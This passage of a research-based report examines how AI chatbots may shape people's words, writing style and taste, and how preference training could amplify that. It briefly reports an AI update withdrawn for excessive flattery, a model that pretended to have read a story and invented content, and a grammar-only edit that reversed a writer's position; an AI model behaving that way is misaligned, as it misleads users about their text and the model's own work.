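The experiment supports the taste link in a way the podcasts cannot, because it shows that what a chatbot said changed people's preferences. Those preferences were between near-synonyms, and the researchers measured them only in the same sitting, so the change may have faded within hours. Daily use of an assistant would give people far more practice than the game's 12 rounds, which could make a preference last, but the experiment did not test repeated sessions.

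There is no sign that chatbots are especially good at changing how people speak. The team notes that the effect on speech was about as large as in studies of people talking to each other, and the experiment had no group that played with a human partner. Assistants differ from human partners mainly in their reach, since a few systems talk to hundreds of millions of people. The same researchers ran a simple simulation in which a single source, connected to many speakers, always used one variant of a word. It also changed the words of people who had no direct contact with it. If real language works similarly, a rater could pick up an assistant's habits without ever using one.

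The experiment also used deliberately neutral synonyms. "Mug" is no more formal than "cup", and neither makes a text sound clever. Words like "intricate" and "meticulous" carry more prestige, which might make them easier to pick up, but readers can also learn to see them as signs of AI writing. The history of "delve" suggests that people may adopt a word without noticing its origin and drop it once they do. Only 15 participants noticed the pattern, too few for the experiment to test whether awareness reverses the effect.

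Participants in the game chose words for their own use, whereas a rater judges a whole answer that someone or something else has written. A person who now says "sofa" may not care whether an answer says "sofa" or "couch", and any slight preference might be outweighed by differences in accuracy, length and tone. A study could test this by asking participants, some weeks after the game, to choose between pairs of answers that differ only in the synonym. It would need many participants, because approval training can magnify even a preference too slight for a small study to detect.

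## What writers and readers prefer, and whether prose is growing more alike

Choosing between whole passages is closer to approval training than choosing between "mug" and "cup". Several studies have had people choose between AI and human prose, and others have measured whether people's writing is becoming more alike. The studies bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: people may use AI assistants' style because it saves effort, they may like it, and they may have come to like it by reading so much of it, which is what model-made taste means.

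### Writers who prefer the AI's version

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write about political questions such as immigration, healthcare and climate policy. Each participant received three statements drawn at random from a pool of 100. For each statement, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph on the same statement, based on the participant's rating, reasons or finished paragraph. Participants edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then said whether they preferred their own paragraph or the AI one for communicating that opinion.

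Participants strictly preferred the AI paragraph in 63.0% of the 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, with no strict preference in the rest. They had edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, usually lightly. Röttger and colleagues point out that convenience is unlikely to explain the result, because participants had already written their own paragraph. When participants preferred the AI paragraph, they said in 52.1% of cases that it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

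This is good evidence that people like what assistants write, but style is only part of the reason. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the AI-assisted ones 23 points higher for informativeness on a 100-point scale, and 9.5 points higher for clarity. Some writers may have chosen the AI's version because its argument was fuller. Most still chose it when the model worked from their finished paragraph, which probably left it less room to add arguments. The experiment did not vary how much AI text people had read beforehand, so it cannot show whether familiarity contributed.

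The same writers objected to some of the changes AI makes. Their average acceptability rating was 81 for sounding clearer but 35 for seeming more politically extreme. Yet readers rated them 4.5 points more extreme when they had used AI. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such changes had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI paragraph.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar split in a smaller experiment. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 relied heavily on it to write the text. Significantly more of these heavy users said their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. Abdulhai and colleagues see a mismatch between the benefit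 people perceive in AI help and what it does to their writing. But the heavy users chose how much to rely on the model, and they may have cared less about the essay to begin with.

### What a recorded choice leaves out

Approval training usually records which text a person chose but not why. If someone prefers a paragraph because it is clear, even though it exaggerates their opinion, the record looks the same as if they had also liked the exaggeration. In Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, the AI paragraph won 80% of the comparisons in which there was a strict preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4, which applies to the whole paragraph, including the exaggeration.

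A reward model can learn to separate clarity from exaggeration if it sees enough comparisons in which only one varies, such as pairs of equally clear paragraphs of which only one exaggerates. This is harder if models tend to produce both together. To remove the exaggeration, Röttger and colleagues trained reward models on their readers' ratings and used them to pick, from several candidate paragraphs, the one that least changed the writer's apparent position. This reduced the distortion, but writers became less willing to accept the AI's text. A developer who trained only on writers' choices would therefore have a reason to bring the exaggeration back.

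But the 63% figure does not show how strongly training would push models towards AI-like prose. Developers mostly ask raters to compare two model-written answers, so a general liking for AI prose raises both rewards without changing the gap between them.

### Readers with and without literary training

Approval also depends on who gives it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed the same instructions to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Two groups then compared the human and AI passages for quality and closeness to the author's style: 28 writers with a creative-writing degree, and 516 college-educated general readers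 recruited through Prolific. Neither group was told which passages were AI-written, which excludes the separate effect of such labels.

For quality, Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.13 among the trained writers and 1.82 among the general readers. These ratios imply that the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57% of the time. The ratios look more extreme than the percentages because each one is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers chose the AI passage 80% of the time, for example, the odds would be 4 to 1 for the AI passage and 1 to 4 for the human one, which gives a ratio of 16.

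The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for ordinary prompting come from this conversion. The figures for fine-tuning, which here means training ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, are the shares that Chakrabarty and colleagues report from their statistical model.

| Readers and question | Ordinary prompting | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
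| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Training on the two groups' judgments of quality would produce very different models. Suppose a model starts out writing both kinds of passage equally often. With λ at 0.1 in the formula for approval training, the general readers' judgments would multiply the odds of the prompted AI kind by about 20, while the trained writers' judgments would cut those odds to less than a ten-thousandth of their starting value.

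The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on quality under ordinary prompting was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this, since literary taste varies. But approval training can magnify a slight average preference even when raters disagree about it.

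The trained writers objected to some AI prose but not all of it. Under ordinary prompting, they tended to reject the passages that Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, scored as most likely to be AI-written. Stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, the share of AI passages that Pangram flagged fell from 97% to 3%, and the trained writers slightly preferred the AI passages to the human ones.

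General readers' approval rose from about 57% to 70% when fine-tuning removed ChatGPT's usual style. This is evidence against the simple idea that reading ChatGPT had taught them to like that style, since their approval should then have fallen. But fine-tuning also brought the passages much closer to the authors' own manner, so readers could still have a learned liking for ChatGPT's style that this closeness outweighed.

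The gap between the two groups does not show how AI text affects taste. Creative-writing courses may teach people to notice clichés, or they may attract people who already do. The trained writers also wrote the human passages. None judged their own work, but they may share a taste that other expert readers do not.

### Whether familiar text is more comfortable to read

One way to look for an effect of exposure is to compare heavy and light users of AI. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) did this in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, as a side analysis in an experiment on how AI text should appear on screen. Their 297 participants each read ten short texts and watched an AI continuation appear slowly, at medium speed, fast, backwards or in random order. Participants who used AI writing tools every day rated reading comfort higher than those who used them less often.

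The effect was very small. The reported test implies that frequency of use explained about 0.7% of the variation in comfort ratings, compared with 19% for the way the text appeared. The evidence that the effect exists is also weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis treated nearly 3,000 ratings as independent when they came from only 297 people, and each person's frequency of use was the same for all ten of their ratings.

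The direction of cause is also unclear. Zhou and colleagues suggest that daily users have become accustomed to AI text, but people who find it comfortable may also be more likely to use it every day. Participants who strongly agreed that AI is helpful gave higher comfort ratings too, so general enthusiasm for AI could explain both daily use and high ratings. Participants rated whether "the way the text appears" was comfortable to read, not whether they liked the style. GPT-4 generated all the texts, so the experiment could not show whether daily users preferred AI prose to human prose.

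Frequency of use is also an imperfect measure of exposure. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that she tries not to read AI text but that people often send her some without her knowing. Someone who never uses an AI assistant may still read AI text every day in emails and news articles. If such people are placed in the low-exposure group, the comparison will tend to understate any real effect.

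### Measuring variety across many writers

The more people use assistants to write, the more AI text raters meet outside their work, whether or not anyone likes it. One possible result is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of style or ideas across many writers. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, the University of Southern California study that Axios reports on, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed 80,238 computer science abstracts, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch and 318,490 Reddit stories. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated how much the scores varied within each month. If everyone starts writing at a similar level of complexity, this variance falls, even if the average stays the same.

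Sourati and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly figures and allowed it to jump or change slope when ChatGPT came out. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release and fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. On Reddit, variance showed no clear trend before the release and declined afterwards. In the Patch articles, variance had been rising slightly, dropped sharply at the release and then continued to fall, though the later decline was only just statistically significant. Local journalists are unlikely to have adopted ChatGPT widely enough to cause an immediate drop, so something else may have changed at Patch around the same time.

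The researchers also used a detection program to estimate the monthly share of AI-written texts, and tested whether this share helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit result deserves some caution because the test used the previous 20 months of both measures, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from roughly 60 months of data. The Patch series was even shorter, so little can be concluded from its null result.

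These trends are evidence about AI use, because the monthly figures include texts that AI wrote or edited. Variance can therefore fall without any change in how people write unaided. Suppose unaided texts still have a variance of 1, AI-edited texts have a variance of 0.6, and both have the same average complexity. If a fifth of all texts are AI-edited, the overall variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, which is 8% lower than if all texts were unaided.

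Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, goes further in Axios, saying that people get used to this predictable language and that even those who don't use AI start to write like it because they want their writing to sound powerful. That would be close to AI models shaping people's taste. The podcast study offers some support for the claim about imitation, since its speakers seem to have adopted some of the words ChatGPT uses often. But a fall in overall variance cannot show that non-users changed their style, or that they did so because they admired AI writing.

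A second part of the study shows more directly that AI editing makes texts more alike. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish them. Across the paper's datasets and models, rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. The polished texts were compared with their own originals, so a change in who was writing or what they wrote about cannot explain the drop.

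Abdulhai and colleagues found convergence in content as well. They used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. They tracked how revision changed the essays with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions. Three newer models made larger changes to the same essays and moved them in a common direction, towards a region where no human essay had been.

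The two papers disagree about how much meaning survives rewriting. Sourati and colleagues conclude that the core content does, because 87% of their similarity scores were above 0.95. But the score for a whole text can stay high despite a change that matters to its author. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

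### Evidence against a steady loss of variety

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examines the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. The prose became denser and harder to read, but the vocabulary within papers became more varied and sentence lengths did not become more uniform. The shift towards denser prose began before LLMs were available, so Kosch and colleagues conclude that LLMs sped it up but did not start it. Words typical of AI text spiked around 2024 and then faded, much as "delve" did in podcasts.

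News articles show no narrowing either. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared online articles from 2018 and 2024 and found that the later ones used more words typical of LLMs, but also had a more varied vocabulary by one of their measures.

Papers can still become more alike when each uses a more varied vocabulary, for example if every author replaces "use" with a mix of "leverage", "harness" and "employ". Kosch and colleagues therefore also measured how often the same four-word phrases occurred in different papers. To compare years fairly, they repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and used the first 2,000 words of each. Shared phrasing started to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had returned to its historical level by 2026.

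Such measures are easily distorted. The publisher prints the same permission notice on the first page of each paper, and how much of it ended up in the extracted text varied from year to year. Kosch and colleagues found an apparent decline in shared phrasing when they left these notices in, but it disappeared when they took them out.

The results from CHI and from Sourati and colleagues may both be right, because they measure different things. The CHI result concerns phrases shared across the full text of accepted papers, while Sourati and colleagues compared the complexity of abstracts from across computer science. Their data also end in November 2024, when AI-typical words were still close to their peak in CHI papers. Prose may have grown more alike for a few years and then less alike, as models changed and authors learned to remove the obvious signs of AI use. This is only a possibility,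 since the CHI data cover one conference and only three years of papers from after AI assistants became widely available.

### How individual approval can produce sameness

People may like each AI-edited text and still end up with less variety than they would want. In Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, readers' impressions of AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of 29 measures, including how confident the writer seemed. This was partly because AI changed weak paragraphs more than strong ones. Writers who seemed relatively unconfident in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three.

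Many of these writers probably welcomed the improvement. But a rater comparing two answers cannot see that thousands of other people are getting similar ones, and nobody asks raters whether they would like everyone to write this way. Even if each choice is reasonable on its own, training on these choices could reduce variety without any rater's taste changing. People may like the style, but more uniform prose does not show that they do, and it is even weaker evidence that exposure made them like it.

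### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* comes closer to the full loop, because it asks whether updates to a model affect the people who use it. Its mathematical model concerns beliefs. A group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence. Since the AI's answer already contains their own beliefs, they count these twice, and the AI then learns from their strengthened beliefs. The group ends up confident in a false answer if

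number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving a reported belief full weight. With 100 users, a trust of slightly more than 0.1 on each side is enough to meet the condition for lock-in. A large population does not automatically meet it, because people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Forces outside the model, such as fact-checking, also work against lock-in.

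The same double counting could occur with taste. If earlier models have influenced what raters like, a developer who treats the raters' approval as independent evidence of quality is partly counting the influence of those models.

To look for such a loop in practice, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. Messages that all concern tax policy, for instance, would be less diverse than messages that also cover prayer and animal rights. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

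The researchers then checked whether diversity suddenly fell faster, or rose more slowly, when the website switched to a new version of a model. Gradual changes in who uses the site should not change the trend suddenly on those dates. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they had the data to test. The results were less consistent on other measures. After the last GPT-3.5 update, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant downward turn, and one turned upwards. Over the whole period, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

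To rule out a change in the mix of users as the cause, the researchers also followed the most active 1%. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but the fall was significant on only two, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occur.

The new versions may have steered conversations towards fewer subjects without changing what users thought or liked. The hypothesis also depends on each version having learned from newer human data, and WildChat cannot show whether that learning caused the drop. Even if it did, the result would apply only to the ideas people bring up, because none of the measures covers prose style or approval.

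A randomised experiment would provide much stronger evidence. The paper suggests that AI companies could run one, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Either design could also test whether the chatbot had changed participants' taste, if they all later judged the same set of answers.

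## Writers who avoid the style of AI text

Exposure to AI text can also make people dislike it, or at least unwilling to sound like it. If raters come to dislike a habit of AI writing, approval training will push the next model away from it. The best-known sign of such a reaction is in scientific abstracts, where some of the words ChatGPT overused became rarer soon after researchers pointed them out.

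### Famous words and inconspicuous ones

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted between 2018 and 2024 on arXiv, where researchers share papers, often before peer review. In March and April 2024, two widely cited studies had named words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "meticulous", "pivotal" and "realm". Use of these words and of "delve" began to fall in April. Use of "significant" and "additionally", which Geng and Trotta had named that spring in a less cited paper, kept rising.

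Other researchers had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall started too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. Their argument doesn't exclude earlier models. GPT-4-turbo already overused "delve" much less than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so authors who switched to the newer model could have contributed to the fall.

Geng and Trotta suggest that "significant" kept rising because it is too common in abstracts to make anyone suspicious. But models may also have kept overusing it after they cut back on "delve". A stronger test would compare words that the same models overuse equally and that differ only in how widely they are known as signs of AI text.

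Even if authors did avoid the famous words, they may not have disliked them. An author who deletes "delve" may only worry that a reviewer will suspect AI use. Geng and Trotta think that many authors still use AI and remove its typical words, which takes little effort. When they told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", it still used these words, but less often.

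### A construction that keeps spreading

A sentence pattern is harder to search for and replace than a word. Many readers complain that AI prose keeps saying what something is not. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines such patterns in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It compares 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. A program found each pattern in the main text, and GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, judged whether a sample of the matches were genuine. The table gives uses per 1,000 words, before any correction for false matches.

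| Pattern | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| "X, not Y" | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| "not only X but Y" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 0.105 |

Matches for "not X but Y" rose by about 30%, but only 58% of the sampled matches were genuine in 2019, compared with 84% in 2026, so genuine uses may have nearly doubled. "Rather than" rose sevenfold, and all its sampled matches were genuine.

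Authors who had become wary of "rather than" might cut it when they revise. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked for this by comparing the first and latest arXiv versions of 793 papers from 2026. The average rate rose slightly, from 0.921 to 0.988 per 1,000 words. It fell in 346 papers and rose in 333, so the increase came from papers that added many uses. The comparison shows no sign of general avoidance, though some authors may have cut the phrase on purpose.

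Some readers do find "rather than" annoying. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. One was annoyed by 11.5% of the uses from 2026 and 1.6% of those from 2019, and the other by 8.3% and none. They had expected the newer uses to annoy them more, which may have made them more alert to the phrase. Only 19 of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one of them annoyed both. But the average 2026 paper contains eight uses, so the researchers estimate that about half of the 2026 papers would annoy each of them at least once.

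Raters, however, seem to like "rather than". In two public collections of human preference judgments, answers containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning than answers without it, after adjusting for length. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the phrase looks careful when used once in a short answer and becomes annoying only when repeated throughout a long text, which a rater comparing two answers never sees. Readers could therefore grow tired of the phrase without the training data reflecting their annoyance.

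The comparison controlled only for length, so raters may have liked something else about those answers. Preference training also did not make "rather than" more common in Tülu 3, an open model that the researchers tested after each stage of training. The ratings are therefore better evidence that raters would not discourage the phrase than that raters caused its rise.

### Why recognition matters

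People can turn against AI style as such only if they can recognise it, or believe they can. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reviews the research on this. In one study, internet users correctly told human text from GPT-3.5 text 51–52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In another, five people who often used AI for writing classified 299 of 300 articles correctly by majority vote.

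That contrast suggests exposure teaches people to recognize AI text, although people who are good at spotting it may also be more likely to use it often. Feedback seems to help. In a third study that Mezeklieva describes, participants who learned after each guess whether they were right averaged 65%, compared with 55% for those who didn't. Someone who reads AI-written emails without knowing it gets no such feedback, and may get used to the style without learning to identify it.

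People also suspect human writing of being AI text. Two other members of Zamaraeva and colleagues' team judged whether short passages were written by AI. They did no better than chance at distinguishing GPT-written papers from 2019 papers, but both were more suspicious of passages containing "rather than". One of them leaned towards AI for 41% of the 2019 passages with the phrase and 21% of those without it. These papers came out years before ChatGPT, so the phrase made human writing look artificial. A writer who has always used it now has a reason to stop, even if they like it.

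### Judging the author along with the text

Believing that AI wrote a text can change how people judge it, even when the words stay the same. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one that better fitted the named style, such as a sonnet or a dream.

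Haverals and Martin randomly assigned participants to see no authors' names, the correct names or swapped names. Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without names, 47.8% with the correct names and 61.5% when it carried Queneau's name. Since all three groups judged the same passages, the names must have caused the 13.7-point difference between the groups that saw correct and swapped names. But participants judged how well a passage fitted a style, and they might have answered differently if asked which passage they liked.

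In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, newsletter writer Max Read responds to a New York Times quiz that asked readers to choose between human and AI passages. He argues that such tests "are often second-order 'identification' tests". On his account, readers guess from the style which passage a person wrote, then prefer it because they want to prefer human writing. They often guess wrong. Read cites a study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people correctly identified the authorship of poems only 46.6% of the time. Readers who choose the AI passage may therefore do so because they think a person wrote it.

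The Queneau experiment allows a rough check of this idea. Across the two groups that saw names, each passage was labeled with the human name half the time, so any effect of the name should cancel out. If people chose GPT-4's version in the blind test only because they guessed wrong about who wrote it, participants in these two groups should have chosen it about 50% of the time on average. They chose it 54.7% of the time, almost the same as in the blind test. Participants seem to have found GPT-4's versions a slightly better fit regardless of who they thought had written them. Beliefs about authorship clearly affect such choices, but they don't explain the blind result. They might matter more when people say which passage they like.

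Even when raters compare two AI answers, one may sound more like AI than the other. If raters treated that answer the way Haverals and Martin's participants treated passages labeled as GPT-4's, it would win about 43% of comparisons against an equally good rival. With λ at 0.1 in the formula for approval training, this would cut the odds of the AI-sounding answer to about a sixteenth of what they were. The real penalty is probably smaller, because raters know that AI wrote both answers.

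AI judges could penalise AI style more heavily than human raters do. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 AI models, whose choices shifted by 34.3 points between correct and swapped names. If AI judges react to style as they do to names, which the experiment did not test, developers who replace human raters with them might train in a stronger aversion to AI style.

### Trying to stay ahead of the model

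Avoiding a feature of AI text signals human authorship only until models avoid it too. People may then have to find something else to change. Mezeklieva studied this possibility by having 105 native English speakers edit news articles to make them more convincing as human writing.

The participants formed 21 chains of five. The first person in each chain edited an article of about 200 words by GPT-5.2, the second edited the first person's version, and so on. Everyone also saw two example texts that supposedly showed how the AI wrote. From the second round on, GPT-5.2 produced these examples by imitating the previous participant's edits and explanations. Mezeklieva only put the edits into the model's instructions and did not retrain it, but the style participants were trying to avoid still changed in response to the previous person's edits.

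A chain would have ended early if two people in a row had felt that their edits failed. No chain did, and 100 of the 105 participants said their version seemed more human than the one they received. This is weak evidence that the editing worked, because no other readers judged the results and people often think they have improved a text they have just edited. By the fifth round, participants were finding fault with an article that four people had already rewritten to sound human.

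The vocabulary of the articles became steadily less varied over the five rounds, while sentence structure showed no systematic change. Groups that want to set themselves apart often invent new words, as in slang, but Mezeklieva's participants couldn't agree on new words with one another and had to keep the article readable. Many replaced words with plainer ones. However, the experiment had no chains in which people edited for another purpose, such as clarity, so repeated editing of any kind might have had the same effect.

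If the result holds outside the experiment, a reaction against AI style could itself make prose more uniform. Read expects taste to keep changing as models improve, and thinks readers may come to prefer clumsier writing because it seems human. Mezeklieva found a possible back-and-forth pattern in some of the participants' reasons for their edits, but only in an exploratory analysis.

### What a self-correcting loop would correct

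Dislike can make the loop self-correcting without returning taste to where it was before AI. Suppose raters who have never met an assistant would choose answers with a certain flourish 70% of the time, each new model uses the flourish as often as raters choose it, and every percentage point of use above 50% lowers the rate at which raters choose it by 0.2 points. The first model uses the flourish 70% of the time, which lowers the raters' rate to 66%. The next model uses it 66% of the time, so the raters' rate recovers to 66.8%. The process settles at about 66.7%, only slightly below the rate for unexposed raters.

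A much stronger dislike would keep the process from settling. If each extra point of use lowered the raters' share by 1.5 points, the share would swing from 70% to 40% and then to 85%. The flourish would go in and out of fashion from one model generation to the next. The dislike is probably stronger for some features than for others.

Writers are unlikely to avoid features of AI text that they don't notice. Geng and Trotta report that "is" and "are" have been getting rarer in abstracts, which they attribute to a subtle and growing influence of AI. Few readers would notice this change, so raters are unlikely to mark text down for it. People could turn against "delve" while getting more used to the rest of the style, so a decline in well-known AI words is poor evidence that taste has recovered from the influence of AI.

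A word can become less common because writers avoid it or because developers make a model use it less, as seems to have happened with "delve" by the time of GPT-5. If the change in the model came from ratings, the feedback loop would have corrected itself, but if the developer acted on mockery in the press, raters' taste may not have changed at all. The best evidence that writers themselves avoid a word comes from unscripted speech, where "delve" also became less common again.

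Editors can let AI write and then delete the obvious signs. Zamaraeva and colleagues, for example, used Claude to draft text throughout their paper and removed ten uses of "rather than" that it had introduced. Counts of words in abstracts cannot distinguish people who hide AI use this way from people who avoid the style while writing unaided. Readers see less AI prose when people write without AI. If writers only hide the signs, readers still see the rest of the style, without the clue that might have put them off it.

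## Users who asked for GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, with GPT-5. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold by comparison. Their complaints are relevant to the taste link because users judged the new model by the old one's manner, and to the return link because OpenAI changed its later models in response.

### What OpenAI changed

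The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose access to GPT-4o |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns for paying users |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 gets a warmer default personality |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 arrives with a more conversational style and a wider choice of tones |
| 19 December 2025 | Users can turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and lists up or down |
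| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality becomes more conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's tone becomes more measured |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes this to the backlash over GPT-5's colder persona. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had not realised how important some of GPT-4o's qualities were to its users, though he still considered GPT-5 better in most respects.

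The August change in personality was small. OpenAI added brief acknowledgements such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy (excessive flattery). It had reason to check, because in April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Altman wanted to make GPT-5 warmer without making it as polarising as GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, so OpenAI was not trying to copy the old model exactly.

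When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure is a poor measure of how many people liked GPT-4o, because users had to pay for it and then pick it over the default. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, so 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Business customers kept GPT-4o in their customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

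### What the protesters missed

Many of the protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two coders marked each post for ten kinds of dependence on the model. About 27% expressed relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a friend, and 13% expressed instrumental dependency, such as having built a workflow that depended on it. These figures include the 6% that expressed both. One user had named their assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and described its sudden removal as a huge blow.

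Neither percentage measures whether users liked GPT-4o's style, because none of the ten codes covers style. The definitions of the two groups also overlap. Lai's codebook lists one-sided emotional bonding under instrumental dependency, but the main text gives it as an example of relational attachment.

Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the protesters wanted back, to classify them. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each of these posts could be assigned up to two reasons: 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style or quality of the model's responses, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

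Only 749 posts, about 3% of those that gave a reason, cited just style or quality. People who missed GPT-4o's manner usually had another complaint, most often the loss of a relationship. The percentages are rough because Wu's reliability checks are still preliminary. In a sample of 200 posts, agreement between a human coder and the majority of five AI models on the style category was only moderate, at 0.58 out of 1.

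Some users complained that GPT-5 performed worse than GPT-4o. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, paraphrases one user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction. The user complained that GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read a story it hadn't. Someone with that experience may prefer GPT-4o because its critiques were better, whether or not they had got used to its style.

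Others objected to having no choice. In Lai's sample, 52% of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned no loss of choice or only hinted at one. The first group contained 31 posts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Lai links the difference to reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone restricts their freedom. If reactance made GPT-4o seem more desirable once it was gone, users preferred it less while they had it than their protests suggest.

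The protesters were also a small, self-selected group. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's sample. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users. Many people who agreed with the protesters probably never posted, but neither did most of those who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change.

### A month with warmer and colder models

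People who used GPT-4o heavily may have liked its manner from the start, so their attachment does not show what exposure did to them. A randomised trial can separate prior taste from the effect of exposure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

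Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards a chosen trait. Adding the vector made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim life experience and express more personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal topics or UK politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

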